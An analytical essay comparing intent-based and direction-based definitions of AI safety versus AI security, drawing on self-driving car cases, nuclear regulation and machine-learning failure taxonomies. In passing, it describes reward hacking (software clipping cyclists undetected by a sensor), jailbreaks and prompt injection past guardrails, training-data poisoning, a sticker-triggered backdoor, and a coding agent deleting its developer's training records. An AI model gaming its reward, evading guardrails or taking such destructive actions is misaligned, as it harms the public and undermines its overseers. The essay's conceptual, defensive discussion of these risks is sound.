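# Malicious Intent or Direction of Harm: Two Ways to Separate AI Safety from AI Security

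## The two questions: who meant the harm, and which way it travels

AI safety and AI security are both fields of research and practice about preventing harm that involves artificial intelligence. A safety researcher might study why a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, while a security researcher might study how a thief could copy the chatbot's model or how a saboteur could corrupt the data it learns from. The fields overlap a good deal, and the people in them disagree about where one ends and the other begins. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the two terms as still "inconsistently defined across researchers, policymakers, and practitioners".

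Much of the confusion between AI safety and AI security comes from two different ways of separating them. Some people use an intent-based split, in which security covers harm that someone meant to cause and safety covers harm that nobody meant. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) argue for this split in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. Other people use a directional split, in which security protects an AI system from the world and safety protects the world from the AI system. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the two fields mostly in these terms in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. CPS-VO's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a project summary on attacks against self-driving vehicles, puts the directional split most neatly, saying that safe and secure learning "protects users from systems and systems from attack".

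Both ways of separating safety from security are in current use, but they classify misuse differently. Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to harm others, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write scam emails. Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), put misuse under security, next to hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts it under safety, defining a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions".

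### One car, four harms

A single self-driving car can show that the two questions are independent. The analyst must first choose the system boundary, which is the line between the car's AI system and its surroundings. Suppose the system is the driving software and the computer that runs it. Passengers, pedestrians, weather, the battery and the company's competitors are then all part of the world. If the analyst counts the battery as part of the system instead, a battery fault no longer comes from outside.

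Some harm is deliberate and directed at the system, as when a competitor's agent copies the driving software off a company server or an intruder slips altered braking code into an update. Both are adversaries, parties that deliberately look for ways to make a system fail or to use it to cause harm. The weakness they exploit, such as an update server with a guessable password, is a vulnerability. Theft belongs here even though the car still drives just as well, because the owner of the stolen model has lost something. Lin and colleagues count the model, its data and the machines that run it as assets, things of value that an adversary may be after.

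Harm to the system can also be accidental. For example, a power fault might scramble part of the memory that stores the car's driving model. The car might then fail to start, and the only cost would be a tow and a new circuit board.

The next case is accidental harm to the world. In heavy rain, the car's software fails to detect a pedestrian, and the car hits her. This is a model defect, a flaw in a model that causes harm in ordinary use with no attacker involved. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating a similar problem in Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone to see the road. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, in one of which the car killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the count had reached nine. According to NHTSA's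 *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes investigators had reviewed, the software had not detected the conditions impairing its view, or had alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation. Throughout, it was investigating a limit of the product, and nobody had attacked the cars.

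The last case is deliberate harm to the world, such as a driver aiming the car at a crowd. The software has no defect, and nobody has broken into it. This is misuse, as with the scam emails.

| | Harm to the system | Harm to the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone meant it** | Stolen or tampered software. By intent: security. By direction: security. | Driver aims the car at a crowd. By intent: security. By direction: safety. |
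| **Nobody meant it** | Power fault corrupts the computer. By intent: safety. By direction: security. | Pedestrian missed in heavy rain. By intent: safety. By direction: safety. |

Every combination of intent and direction has a plausible example, so knowing who meant the harm does not determine which way it went. Under either split, tampered software is a security problem and the missed pedestrian is a safety problem. Most people think of these cases first, which is probably why two colleagues can use the words differently for years without noticing. They notice when somebody brings up the driver and the crowd, or the power fault, each of which is a safety problem under one split and a security problem under the other.

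The power fault is the stranger of the two cases. The directional split seems to make a scrambled memory chip a security problem, though few people would call a security team about one. Qi and colleagues avoid this by describing security as protecting the system from "malicious external actors". That is sensible, but it leaves accidental damage to the system outside both fields. The grid applies the directional split by direction alone, regardless of malice.

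The case of the driver and the crowd matters much more, because much of the worry about AI concerns people who would use a working system to harm others. Guardrails complicate this case too. Many AI systems have these trained refusals, filters or other measures meant to stop a model from doing harmful things. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to build a weapon. A self-driving car that brakes for people whatever its driver wants has something similar. A driver who has to disable the braking before he can hit the crowd harms the system before he harms the world.

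Many real incidents span two cells like this. If the intruder alters the braking code on Monday and the car runs someone over on Tuesday, sorting by intent treats the whole incident as one deliberate act and assigns it to security, while sorting by direction assigns Monday's damage to security and Tuesday's to safety. Qi and colleagues describe such chains in the directional way and conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. Oddly, Lin and colleagues also describe a hijacked vehicle as a security breach that causes a safety failure, although by their own definition a crash that the hijacker wanted isn't a safety matter. Since even advocates of the intent-based split slip into the directional one when they give an example, it is not surprising that others do too.

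### Harm that nobody designed

Suppose instead that the car's developer trained its driving software in a simulator, with a score that rose for quick trips and fell whenever a simulated bumper sensor registered a collision. After millions of runs, the software learns to cut corners when turning, clipping simulated cyclists at an angle the sensor doesn't detect. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. It is also misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users want. If the software drives the same way on real streets and hurts a cyclist, that is also emergent misbehavior, meaning harmful conduct that arises from training or operation and that the developer didn't design and no attacker caused.

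By direction the cyclist is an easy case. The harm went from the system to the world, so it belongs to safety.

The case is harder to classify by intent. No one meant to harm the cyclist, so on a strict reading it was an accident, and Lin and colleagues do put misaligned objectives and undesirable emergent behavior under safety. But rain falls on every part of the road alike, whereas the training process tried millions of ways of driving and kept one that got past the sensor, much as an adversary probing the car for weaknesses would have done. The case therefore looks a bit like both categories in the intent-based split, deliberate harm and accident.

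Separating safety from security by intent depends partly on whether a machine can intend anything, and published definitions differ on that. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and recorded separately what caused each risk and whether the outcome was intentional. They count an outcome as intentional if it was the expected result of pursuing a goal, and the cause can be a human or an AI system, so their scheme allows for intentional harm by an AI system. Lin and colleagues, who reserve security for malicious actors such as hackers, criminal groups and hostile states, have no category for intentional harm by an AI system.

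The same database gives a rough idea of how often intent is left unclear. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could classify, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional, while the frameworks gave no clear indication for the remaining 30% or so. That last figure calls for some caution because it measures how people wrote their frameworks, and a single follow-up question to the author would have settled some of those cases. Still, 30% is a large share of unclear cases for a distinction that depends entirely on intent.

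Even human intent is sometimes unclear. Qi and colleagues point to casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and give the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 as an example. Similarly, a teenager who holds up a homemade stop sign to see whether a self-driving car will brake means to fool the car but not to cause a pile-up behind it.

### Why the label matters

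The distinction between "safety" and "security" matters because organizations use the words to assign work. In a company, the label on a bug report can determine whether it goes to the people who retrain the model or the people who look for intruders. In government, the label can determine whether anyone deals with the problem at all. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" regulation and assume the term includes defense against attackers. The policymakers who listen to them come from fields where safety means preventing accidents, so they write rules about accidents and unintentionally leave out attackers.

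Car makers already work under rules that depend on such wording. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise because a driving function is poorly specified or performs poorly, as when sensors and software misread the road. This includes the pedestrian in the rain. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, such as the tampered software. It also excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, a separate series on failures in a car's electrical and electronic systems, where the power fault would normally belong. Finally, it excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which rules out the driver and the crowd and leaves only one of the four cells. Confusingly, the standard does cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but this means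 something much milder than an attack, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be coping.

The choice of term also affects what gets funded. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, invited proposals for a program on the safety of systems with machine-learning components. Together with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, it offered $20 million over two years. The call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), covered a broad range of failures, including prediction errors, system crashes and "competently achieving unintended objectives", a phrase that fits the car that clips cyclists. The last item in its list of exclusions was "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries".

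In 2023, an engineer who wanted a car's cameras to recognize a stop sign through heavy rain could apply for the funding, but a colleague who wanted them to recognize one that a prankster had covered in misleading stickers could not. He would have had to look to something like the military research agency DARPA, whose program on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception paid for defenses against attacks on AI systems, as Qi and colleagues note. The two engineers' methods might have had a lot in common, since Lin and colleagues observe that techniques that make a model more robust in general can serve both AI safety and AI security.

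NSF's division of the work is not obviously a mistake. Another agency was funding the other half, and NSF had a limited budget for its own program, for which it later announced $10.9 million in awards. But the exclusion is unclear in some cases. It plainly covers tampered software, but that is a security problem under either split, so we can't tell from it which split NSF had in mind. An engineer with a plan to stop drivers from aiming cars at crowds would have had to guess whether NSF considered such a driver an "adversary" against whom one "secures" a car, or a danger to the public of the sort the program was meant to reduce.

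## The case for splitting by intent

The best argument for splitting by intent is that accidents and attacks need different defenses even when the damage looks the same. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, an example similar to one in Lin and colleagues' slides from October 2025. If the model learned the wrong dose from poor training data, the developer should train it better. If somebody instead gave the chatbot instructions disguised as ordinary text, which is called prompt injection, the developer needs to check and filter what the chatbot reads, because better medical data won't stop the next person who tries that.

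Lin and colleagues build their definitions around this difference. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They define AI security as its ability to "remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" and so preserve its confidentiality, integrity and availability. These standard computer security terms mean that secrets stay secret, nobody makes unauthorized changes, and the system keeps running for the people entitled to use it.

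Lin and colleagues argue that a security problem requires an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model has memorized patient records, and a blackmailer wants them. The records are the asset, the blackmailer is the adversary, and the vulnerability is that the model repeats a record when a question is phrased in a certain way. If the records held nothing private, the blackmailer would have no reason to attack, and if the model never repeated them, he would get nothing. Lin and colleagues say in their slides that security would be unnecessary without adversaries. Safety would still be necessary, because self-driving cars would still fail to detect pedestrians in the rain even if everyone meant well. They write that the nearest thing to an adversary in safety work is complexity, uncertainty or an incomplete understanding of how the system behaves.

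### A checksum and a secret key

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. Alice sends Bob an instruction to pay someone $100, over a line where static sometimes garbles the text. To help Bob notice errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number that a public formula produces from the message. Bob runs the same formula on the message he receives. If his number differs from hers, he asks her to resend it.

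A 32-bit checksum has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If static scrambles the message at random, the result has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching the value Bob expects. On a line that garbled a thousand messages a day, Bob would fail to detect one about every 11,800 years.

Now suppose Eve controls the line. She changes $100 to $9,000, runs the public formula on the altered message and attaches the new checksum. Bob's comparison will come out right every time she does this. A longer checksum wouldn't help. With 64 bits, static would get past Bob only about once in 18 billion billion cases, but Eve could still compute the matching checksum for any message she altered.

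To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change the amount, but without the key she can't compute the matching code, so she has to guess. Against a well-designed 32-bit code, each guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of working, which is no better than random static would do. She can guess many times, which is one reason real codes are usually longer.

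The analogy has limits. A keyed code catches static as well as Eve, so for messages the security tool nearly makes the safety tool redundant. But defending a chatbot against intruders doesn't teach it the correct dose of a drug. AI developers also lack anything as dependable as a secret key. Qi and colleagues observed in 2024 that attackers could easily get around the training meant to make chatbots refuse harmful requests, and could fool the filters that developers added.

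### Average cases and worst cases

The checksum works against static because an engineer can measure how often static garbles a message and choose a checksum long enough to make undetected errors as rare as she likes. Qi and colleagues argue that accidental failures in AI systems are similar. Once engineers have identified such a risk, it stays fairly stable, and with enough data they can estimate its probability, although a rare failure may still surprise them. Adversaries change their methods and target the weakest point, so past frequencies are a poor guide to what they will do next. A failure that happens by accident one time in a million can happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it.

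Suppose a self-driving car's software misreads one stop sign in a million, when shadows fall across the sign in a particular pattern. A fleet that passes five million stop signs a day will make about five such mistakes, scattered across the country. The company can estimate how many will end in a crash and decide how much to spend on a fix. Then somebody works out the pattern and reproduces it on one sign with black tape. All 2,000 of the company's cars that pass that sign each day now misread it. The fleet still reads more than 99.9% of its stop signs correctly, but any of its cars that reaches this sign may not stop for people crossing there.

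The same difference appears in the mathematics. Write L(m, x) for the damage that results when a model m meets a situation x. The two kinds of engineer are then trying to solve different problems:

- Safety: choose m to minimize the average of L(m, x), where x comes from the situations of ordinary use.
- Security: choose m to minimize the maximum of L(m, x), where x can be anything an adversary is able to arrange.

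Computer scientists call the security problem a minimax game because the defender tries to minimize the harm that the attacker tries to maximize. A developer can greatly reduce the average harm without reducing the worst case. For instance, developers collect thousands of forbidden requests and train a chatbot to refuse them. The chatbot then gives harmful answers to similar requests less often, but an attacker only needs to find one different request that it will answer.

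People should therefore judge the same guardrail differently depending on its purpose. A filter that stops 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests may be excellent protection for ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, but a security researcher who finds one reliable way past it will consider it largely broken. Qi and colleagues think critics often miss this and dismiss safety measures as worthless because attackers can defeat them. They cite earlier image-recognition research in which a defense that attackers had already learned to bypass still made a model considerably better at handling everyday image corruption.

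Security engineers made this point long before chatbots. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which machines prove to each other who they are. Although a protocol may involve only two to five messages, one published protocol contained a serious flaw that nobody noticed for 12 years, and another, which Needham helped design, had one that lasted 17. Protocols are hard to get right because the designer must assume that an enemy controls the network and makes it give answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this "Satan's computer" with Murphy's computer, which suffers only from random errors and mistakes.

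Anderson and Needham describe a bank fraud that shows how little one can learn about Satan's computer from experience with Murphy's. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work at night while its mainframes were busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card, but it didn't tie the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine wrote someone else's account number onto his own card, typed in his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. A worn magnetic strip might well garble an account number, but it would hardly ever change it into another customer's and leave everything else readable, so the bank could have counted every malfunction for years without learning anything about the fraud.

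Still, "Programming Satan's Computer" treats accidents and attacks as related. In the surveys of banks and electricity meters that it cites, most real security failures came from people exploiting ordinary blunders in design and management. It also expresses the hope that lessons from programming against an attacker will help engineers who program against accidents. An organization that separated its safety and security teams too strictly would lose some of these shared lessons.

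### Nuclear plants and Microsoft's engineers

The nuclear power sector has long separated safety from security by intent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines nuclear safety in terms of accidents, such as those caused by an earthquake, a burst pipe or an operator's mistake. It defines nuclear security in terms of theft, sabotage and other malicious acts.

Direction of harm plays little part in how the nuclear field separates safety from security. According to the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), the two share the purpose of protecting people, society and the environment, and at a power plant both do so by preventing a large release of radioactive material. Whether an earthquake or a saboteur wrecks the cooling system, the radiation travels from the plant to the public. The nuclear field has practical reasons for separating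 the two events, although sorting by direction alone would put both under safety.

One reason to split by intent is that safety and security call for different ways of handling information. A nuclear plant that narrowly avoids an accident should tell other plants so that they don't repeat its mistake, but it should tell as few people as possible about a gap in its defenses. Qi and colleagues note that the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because sharing the latter could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators had to be careful about the distinction, since Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security.

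Nuclear safety and security also use different methods, much as the argument about averages would predict. Engineers commonly estimate the probability of an accident, but the IAEA report says such techniques are difficult to apply to security. Instead, the government typically specifies a "design basis threat", a level of attack that the plant's operator must be able to withstand. The operator can't work this out alone, because the state holds the intelligence about terrorists.

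Nuclear safety and nuclear security also developed separately in law. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by two of the agency's advisory groups, traces the main safety treaties, including the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which entered into force in 1987, grew out of fears that someone might steal material for a bomb. In 2005 countries strengthened that convention and adopted another treaty against nuclear terrorism. Both security treaties oblige governments to punish offenders. The safety treaties contain no such duty, since an event such as an earthquake has no offender to prosecute.

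Nuclear experts have also found that separating safety from security causes problems. For example, a barrier that delays intruders can also delay emergency crews or trap staff inside. The 2023 report calls for a more integrated culture, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) covers the terms of both fields. But the two fields can cooperate more closely without giving up the distinction, and nuclear experts still use it.

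Machine-learning engineers have used the same distinction. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint project of Microsoft and Harvard, lists 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert a system, and six unintended ones. In one of its examples of an intentional failure, a malicious supplier trains a sign-reading model to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it carries a special sticker. The unintended failures include a case where developers forget to test what happens when the wind has knocked the stop sign down. Reward hacking is also on the unintended list, along with fog and image noise.

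The document's column on access may be its most useful part for the intent-based split. For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked whether the attacker breaks the usual technical rules about who may use a system. Seven of the 11 attacks do not involve breaking them. Somebody who steals a model by asking it a long series of careful questions, or who feeds it misleading examples, may have the same permissions as any other user and differ only in what he is trying to do. One group of researchers copied a credit-scoring model with 1,150 queries in under 10 minutes. A company that defined security as keeping out people without permission would therefore miss most of the attacks on the list.

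The document led Microsoft to change its development process so that engineers building machine-learning systems would identify the threats to them before release. But it is now mainly of historical interest. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) defines security failures by a loss of the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures largely by harm to users or society. Those definitions depend on what is harmed and don't mention motive. Microsoft (2026) updated this taxonomy in June 2026. The 2019 list shows that a large company could work with an intent-based split, but not that the industry settled on one.

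### When nobody knows who did it

One objection to splitting by intent is that people often have to respond to a failure before they know whether anyone meant it. Suppose a hospital's software starts recommending too much warfarin, a blood thinner. A supplier may have changed the units in a data file, or somebody may have tampered with the model's training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers did such tampering, corrupting a warfarin model's training data at a rate of 8% and changing the recommended dose by about 75% for half the patients. Whatever the cause, the doctors must stop using the software without waiting for an investigation into motives. If an attacker had ordinary permissions, investigators may not be able to tell quickly from the logs whether the change was deliberate.

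The nuclear field deals with this by keeping the emergency response independent of intent. The IAEA's 2010 report says operators should have a single command center and emergency plans that cover both safety and security events. The police may join later if the cause turns out to be an attack.

Intent may remain unclear even after a complete investigation, as it did with Microsoft's Tay. The chatbot learned partly from conversations with Twitter users, and within 16 hours it was producing offensive messages. Siva Kumar and colleagues list the episode as a poisoning attack, which corrupts the data a model learns from. Qi and colleagues put it in a gray area between accident and attack, because the users may only have been playing.

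Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intent". The users who taught Tay to be offensive presumably meant it to say offensive things, so in that sense the failure was deliberate, but many of them may not have meant to hurt anybody. Tay was a security failure if security requires only a wish to make the system misbehave, but at least partly a safety failure if security requires a wish to do harm. Lin and colleagues mostly write about malicious actors, but they define an adversary as someone who seeks "to cause harm, achieve unauthorized objectives, or disrupt operations". A prankster with no malice fits that definition. Their slides show a spectrum from hardware failure through negligence to targeted attack, with the boundary somewhere in the middle.

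A defender of the intent-based split can reasonably reply that its job is to sort threat models and defenses, not finished incidents. A threat model describes who or what might make a system fail and what means they would have. Before launch, Tay's designers had to decide whether to expect ordinary conversation with the occasional rude remark, or to expect that some people would search for the most damaging messages. They could decide this without knowing any particular user's motives. The second assumption was clearly the right one for a public website. A bored teenager and a hostile intelligence service both search for the worst case, and limiting what a chatbot learns from strangers helps against either. Likewise, the hospital's engineers can add checks for wrong units and for tampering without first finding out what happened on Monday.

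This reply works, but it changes the view. The difference now depends on whether someone is searching for a way to make the system fail, and malice no longer matters. Whether a model could do the searching is a further question. The reply also gives up the claim that the distinction can tell a company where to send an incident report. But Lin and colleagues hope their distinction will help governments write regulations, with incident response on the security side, and one of their slides has the words "Intent Determines the Domain" above an example of a chatbot that has already given harmful advice. I think they are right about an engineer planning a defense, but the distinction comes too late to be much use to whoever receives the incident report.

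### What the definitions leave out

Lin and colleagues' definitions have another problem. They are supposed to divide harm by intent alone, but their wording also divides it by direction. They define safety as preventing unintended harm by the system to "individuals, environments, or institutions", and security as preventing intentional attacks on the system's own "data, algorithms, or operations".

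Neither definition covers the driver who aims a self-driving car at a crowd. Safety is defined by unintended harm, and he intends it. Security is defined by attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and he hasn't attacked the car's. A split by intent alone would still put him under security.

Lin and colleagues say in their commentary that deliberate misuse should count as a security problem. Their main example is an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a chatbot's filters and obtain malicious code. Their definition already covers this attacker, because the guardrail he defeats is part of the system. A harder case is a fraudster who asks for a polite email in the style of a bank and gets one, because nothing about the request looks wrong. A table in their paper lists preventing "intentional misuse for generating disinformation or malicious code" as a security goal for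 chatbots, and doesn't require that anyone bypass a filter first. I can't find support for that in the definition. One could stretch "attacks on its operations" to include any use the developer would dislike, but then misusing any tool would count as attacking it.

Their use of the word "misuse" makes this harder to follow, because they also apply it to accidents, such as a patient relying on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice. They assign that kind of misuse to safety.

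The definition would be easy to repair. Security could mean resisting deliberate harm, whether the adversary attacks the system or simply uses it. The split would then depend on intent alone, as its name suggests, and the driver and the fraudster would both fall under security. It would also make a company's security team responsible for every crime a customer commits with a product that works as intended.

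## The case for splitting by direction of harm

Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to cheat people, without tampering with it. Splitting by direction of harm spares the security team from having to prevent this, because the chatbot hasn't been harmed. The harm runs from the system to the people he cheats, so preventing it is a safety problem even though the fraud is deliberate.

An early version of the idea appears in *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992), where the computer scientists Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson called a system safety-critical if its failure could harm people directly, and security-critical if its failure could help someone else harm them. A railway signal that fails can cause a collision by itself, whereas a leaked password causes harm only if somebody uses it. Their distinction depends on how harm reaches people, while the directional split depends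 on whether the system or the world is harmed. But neither depends on whether anyone made the system fail on purpose.

A later version separates the two entirely by direction of harm. Safety is about a system harming its environment, and security is about the environment harming the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, credits this version to Bloomfield and Rushby, who study how to justify trust in high-risk systems. Zhao thinks it is incomplete as a definition but captures the main difference well.

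Qi and colleagues apply the same idea to AI and call the two sides "objectives of protection". Their safety examples include cars that hit pedestrians, chatbots that mislead people, and AI systems that escape human control. Their security examples are all parts or properties of the system itself, such as training data that an attacker might corrupt or private records that he might extract.

### One dimension out of four

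Direction is only part of the framework. Qi and colleagues compare safety and security along four dimensions:

| Dimension | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective of protection** | Keep the system from harming its surroundings | Keep malicious outsiders from harming or exploiting the system |
| **Threat model** | Mostly accidents | Deliberate attacks |
| **Problem framing** | Estimate how likely a failure is | Prepare for the worst case |
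| **Governance and liability** | Standards and procedures that prevent accidents | Measures that deter and stop attackers |

Of the four dimensions, only the objective of protection concerns the direction of harm. The threat model is the same as the intent-based split, and the problem framing follows from it. All four dimensions agree in most familiar cases, but a driver who aims his car at a crowd is a safety problem by objective and a security problem by threat model. Qi and colleagues describe what the two fields have "typically" done and do not try to settle such cases. Their main demand is that anyone managing AI risk deal with both safety and security, whatever words they use.

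One governance argument for splitting by direction of harm is that safety and security need different experts, and an organization that employs only one kind may not notice that it lacks the other. In aviation, safety officials enforce standards for aircraft and flight procedures, while security officials screen passengers, reinforce cockpit doors and put police on planes. American makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. Legislation in 2022 made this a requirement.

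Liability is harder to fit into the directional split. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company could be liable if it released a model without guardrails and the model caused harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user broke through the guardrails to do the same harm, the user's act might break the legal link between the company and the harm. The harm travels from the system to the world in both cases, so a court couldn't use direction to decide who should pay and would want to know whether somebody deliberately defeated a protection.

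### Two official glossaries

Governments have mostly defined AI safety and AI security by direction of harm. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans for a state body to test advanced AI, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The document defines AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which "could be deliberate or accidental". It defines AI security as protecting AI systems from attacks by malicious actors who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. Under these definitions, a terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a chemical weapon is a safety problem, and a thief who copies the chatbot is a security problem. The government called these working definitions and acknowledged disagreement about the terms.

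The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science for governments, divides the terms in much the same way. It counts both misuse and malfunctions under safety, and defines a secure AI system as one that is "resilient to technical interference", such as a cyberattack or a leak of its source code. Its glossary distinguishes deliberate from accidental harm, with separate entries for "malicious use" and "malfunction", but the report doesn't use that distinction to separate safety from security.

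Lin and colleagues object that documents like this one often treat safety as an "all-encompassing effort" to manage every risk from advanced AI. They suspect that fear of rare but irreversible catastrophes has helped broaden the word's meaning. The objection has some merit, because a broad use of "safety" can crowd out security. When Qi and colleagues searched a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models, they found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. But the two official glossaries still count some events as failures of security alone, such as when a thief copies a model and loses the copy before anyone uses it.

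### Deciding without a motive

Splitting by direction of harm lets people classify harm to the public before they know why it happened. If a hospital's software recommends too much warfarin, that is a safety problem whether or not anyone tampered with the data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was likewise a safety failure, whatever its users intended.

Splitting by direction of harm also makes engineers name what they are protecting, which they can do without knowing who might attack it. Qi and colleagues list training data, the model's files, the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot, and users' conversations with it. They also list availability, which an attacker can damage with "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use as much time and energy as possible.

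Naming the thing at risk also helps show who may decide to accept the risk. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a critique of current AI safety practice, argues that security is accountable to the owner of a policy and safety to society. A company might reasonably decide not to guard an old model, since the loss would be its own, but it can't decide on behalf of pedestrians that its cars needn't brake for them. The contrast weakens if a thief could use the old model to hurt people, because leaving it unguarded then puts other people at risk too.

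The most interesting advantage of splitting by direction of harm is that it gives engineers a reason to study how to attack and defend guardrails while the stakes are low. In 2024 researchers were arguing about whether "jailbreaks", inputs that get a chatbot past its guardrails, were worth worrying about. Critics pointed out that a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for building a bomb were naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a property of the system, so an attacker who breaks it has caused a security failure even if the instructions are useless. Studying these failures early seems right, because the same guardrail may later be used on a model whose instructions work.

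If security means protecting the system from people, a jailbreak is a security failure whatever the person's motive, because the guardrail is the thing to protect. Someone who splits by intent can also call it a security failure, since people attempt jailbreaks on purpose, but many of them are researchers or merely curious and don't mean to harm anyone.

Qi and colleagues' discussion of watermarks follows the same pattern. A watermark is a signal, often imperceptible, that marks text or images as the work of AI. It serves safety by helping the public recognize AI-generated content. Whether somebody can remove it is a security question. Text watermarks are hard to secure because an attacker with enough information could produce a document with the same meaning and no watermark. Policymakers who miss the difference may pass a rule that works well for honest publishers and expect it to stop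 forgers too.

Defending a property for its own sake can also cause harm. In adversarial training, developers train a model on the kinds of inputs attackers use. This makes the model harder to fool but can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A team that thought only about protecting a car's vision software from attackers could make it worse at detecting pedestrians.

### The hijacked car

Critics of the directional split can point out that a single event often harms both the system and the world, as when a hijacker takes over a self-driving car and runs someone down. Such an incident would be labeled both safety and security, which is a problem if a label is meant to send the report to one team. Qi and colleagues accept the double label, though they note that a security failure needn't lead to any harm outside the system.

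The double label is often useful because there are two things to fix. One team can close the hole the hijacker used, and another can fit an emergency brake that the driving software cannot override. Zhao gives an example of what goes wrong when reviewers have only one word. A developer argues that its self-driving car is safe because it has a measure against every hazard it identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs a version that changes the threshold at which the car registers what its sensors detect. Reviewers who see only a "safety problem" may ask whether the list of hazards was complete, but not ask for evidence that the update check works or for an analysis of who might attack it.

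Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so Zhao proposes that engineers translate security as *anbao*, which Chinese speakers already use for guarding people and institutions. He also notes that safety features, such as a remote diagnostic port or an emergency maintenance password, can give attackers a way in.

Some cases are hard to classify even with both labels. When a blackmailer extracts patient records from a hospital's model, Qi and colleagues treat it as an attack on the system's confidentiality. Yet the model works as well as before, and the harm falls on patients, who are part of the world. "Harm to the system" here means the loss of a property that somebody was relying on. The directional split still works on that reading, but it is less simple than the slogan about protecting systems from the world and the world from systems.

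It also complicates counting incidents. A regulator that tallies safety and security incidents separately would count the hijacked car twice, and separate safety and security agencies might each leave the case to the other.

### Where the system ends

The system boundary is a bigger problem than the chain. The UK government defines an AI system as the complete hardware and software setup through which someone develops, deploys or provides a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it more narrowly, as one or more models combined with other components such as a chat interface. A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software, might delete its own training records from the developer's servers. Under the UK definition, the servers are part of the system, so the damage stays inside it and has no direction. Under the narrower description, the servers are arguably outside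 the system, so the harm runs from the system to the world.

Two companies can draw sensible system boundaries and still disagree about the direction of the same harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for a company called RobotCorp that uses an AI coding agent. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as it has configured it but not for the underlying model, Google's Gemini 2.5, which it treats as part of the environment. Suppose a flaw in that model leads the agent to write harmful code into the robots' software. Judged by direction alone, this is a security problem for RobotCorp, because something in the environment has damaged its system, but a safety problem for Google, because its system has harmed a customer.

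The intent-based split handles this case better. Nobody meant the code to be harmful, so it was an accident wherever anyone draws the line.

A supporter of the directional split can reply that engineers have to choose a boundary anyway. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* recommends that every safety case state what is inside the boundary, what belongs to the environment and what is out of scope, and record how the system may change while the case applies. A company can write all of this down before an incident, but it can't write down what an intruder will intend. This reply works within one organization, but a supplier and its customer will keep classifying the same event differently unless somebody imposes a common boundary.

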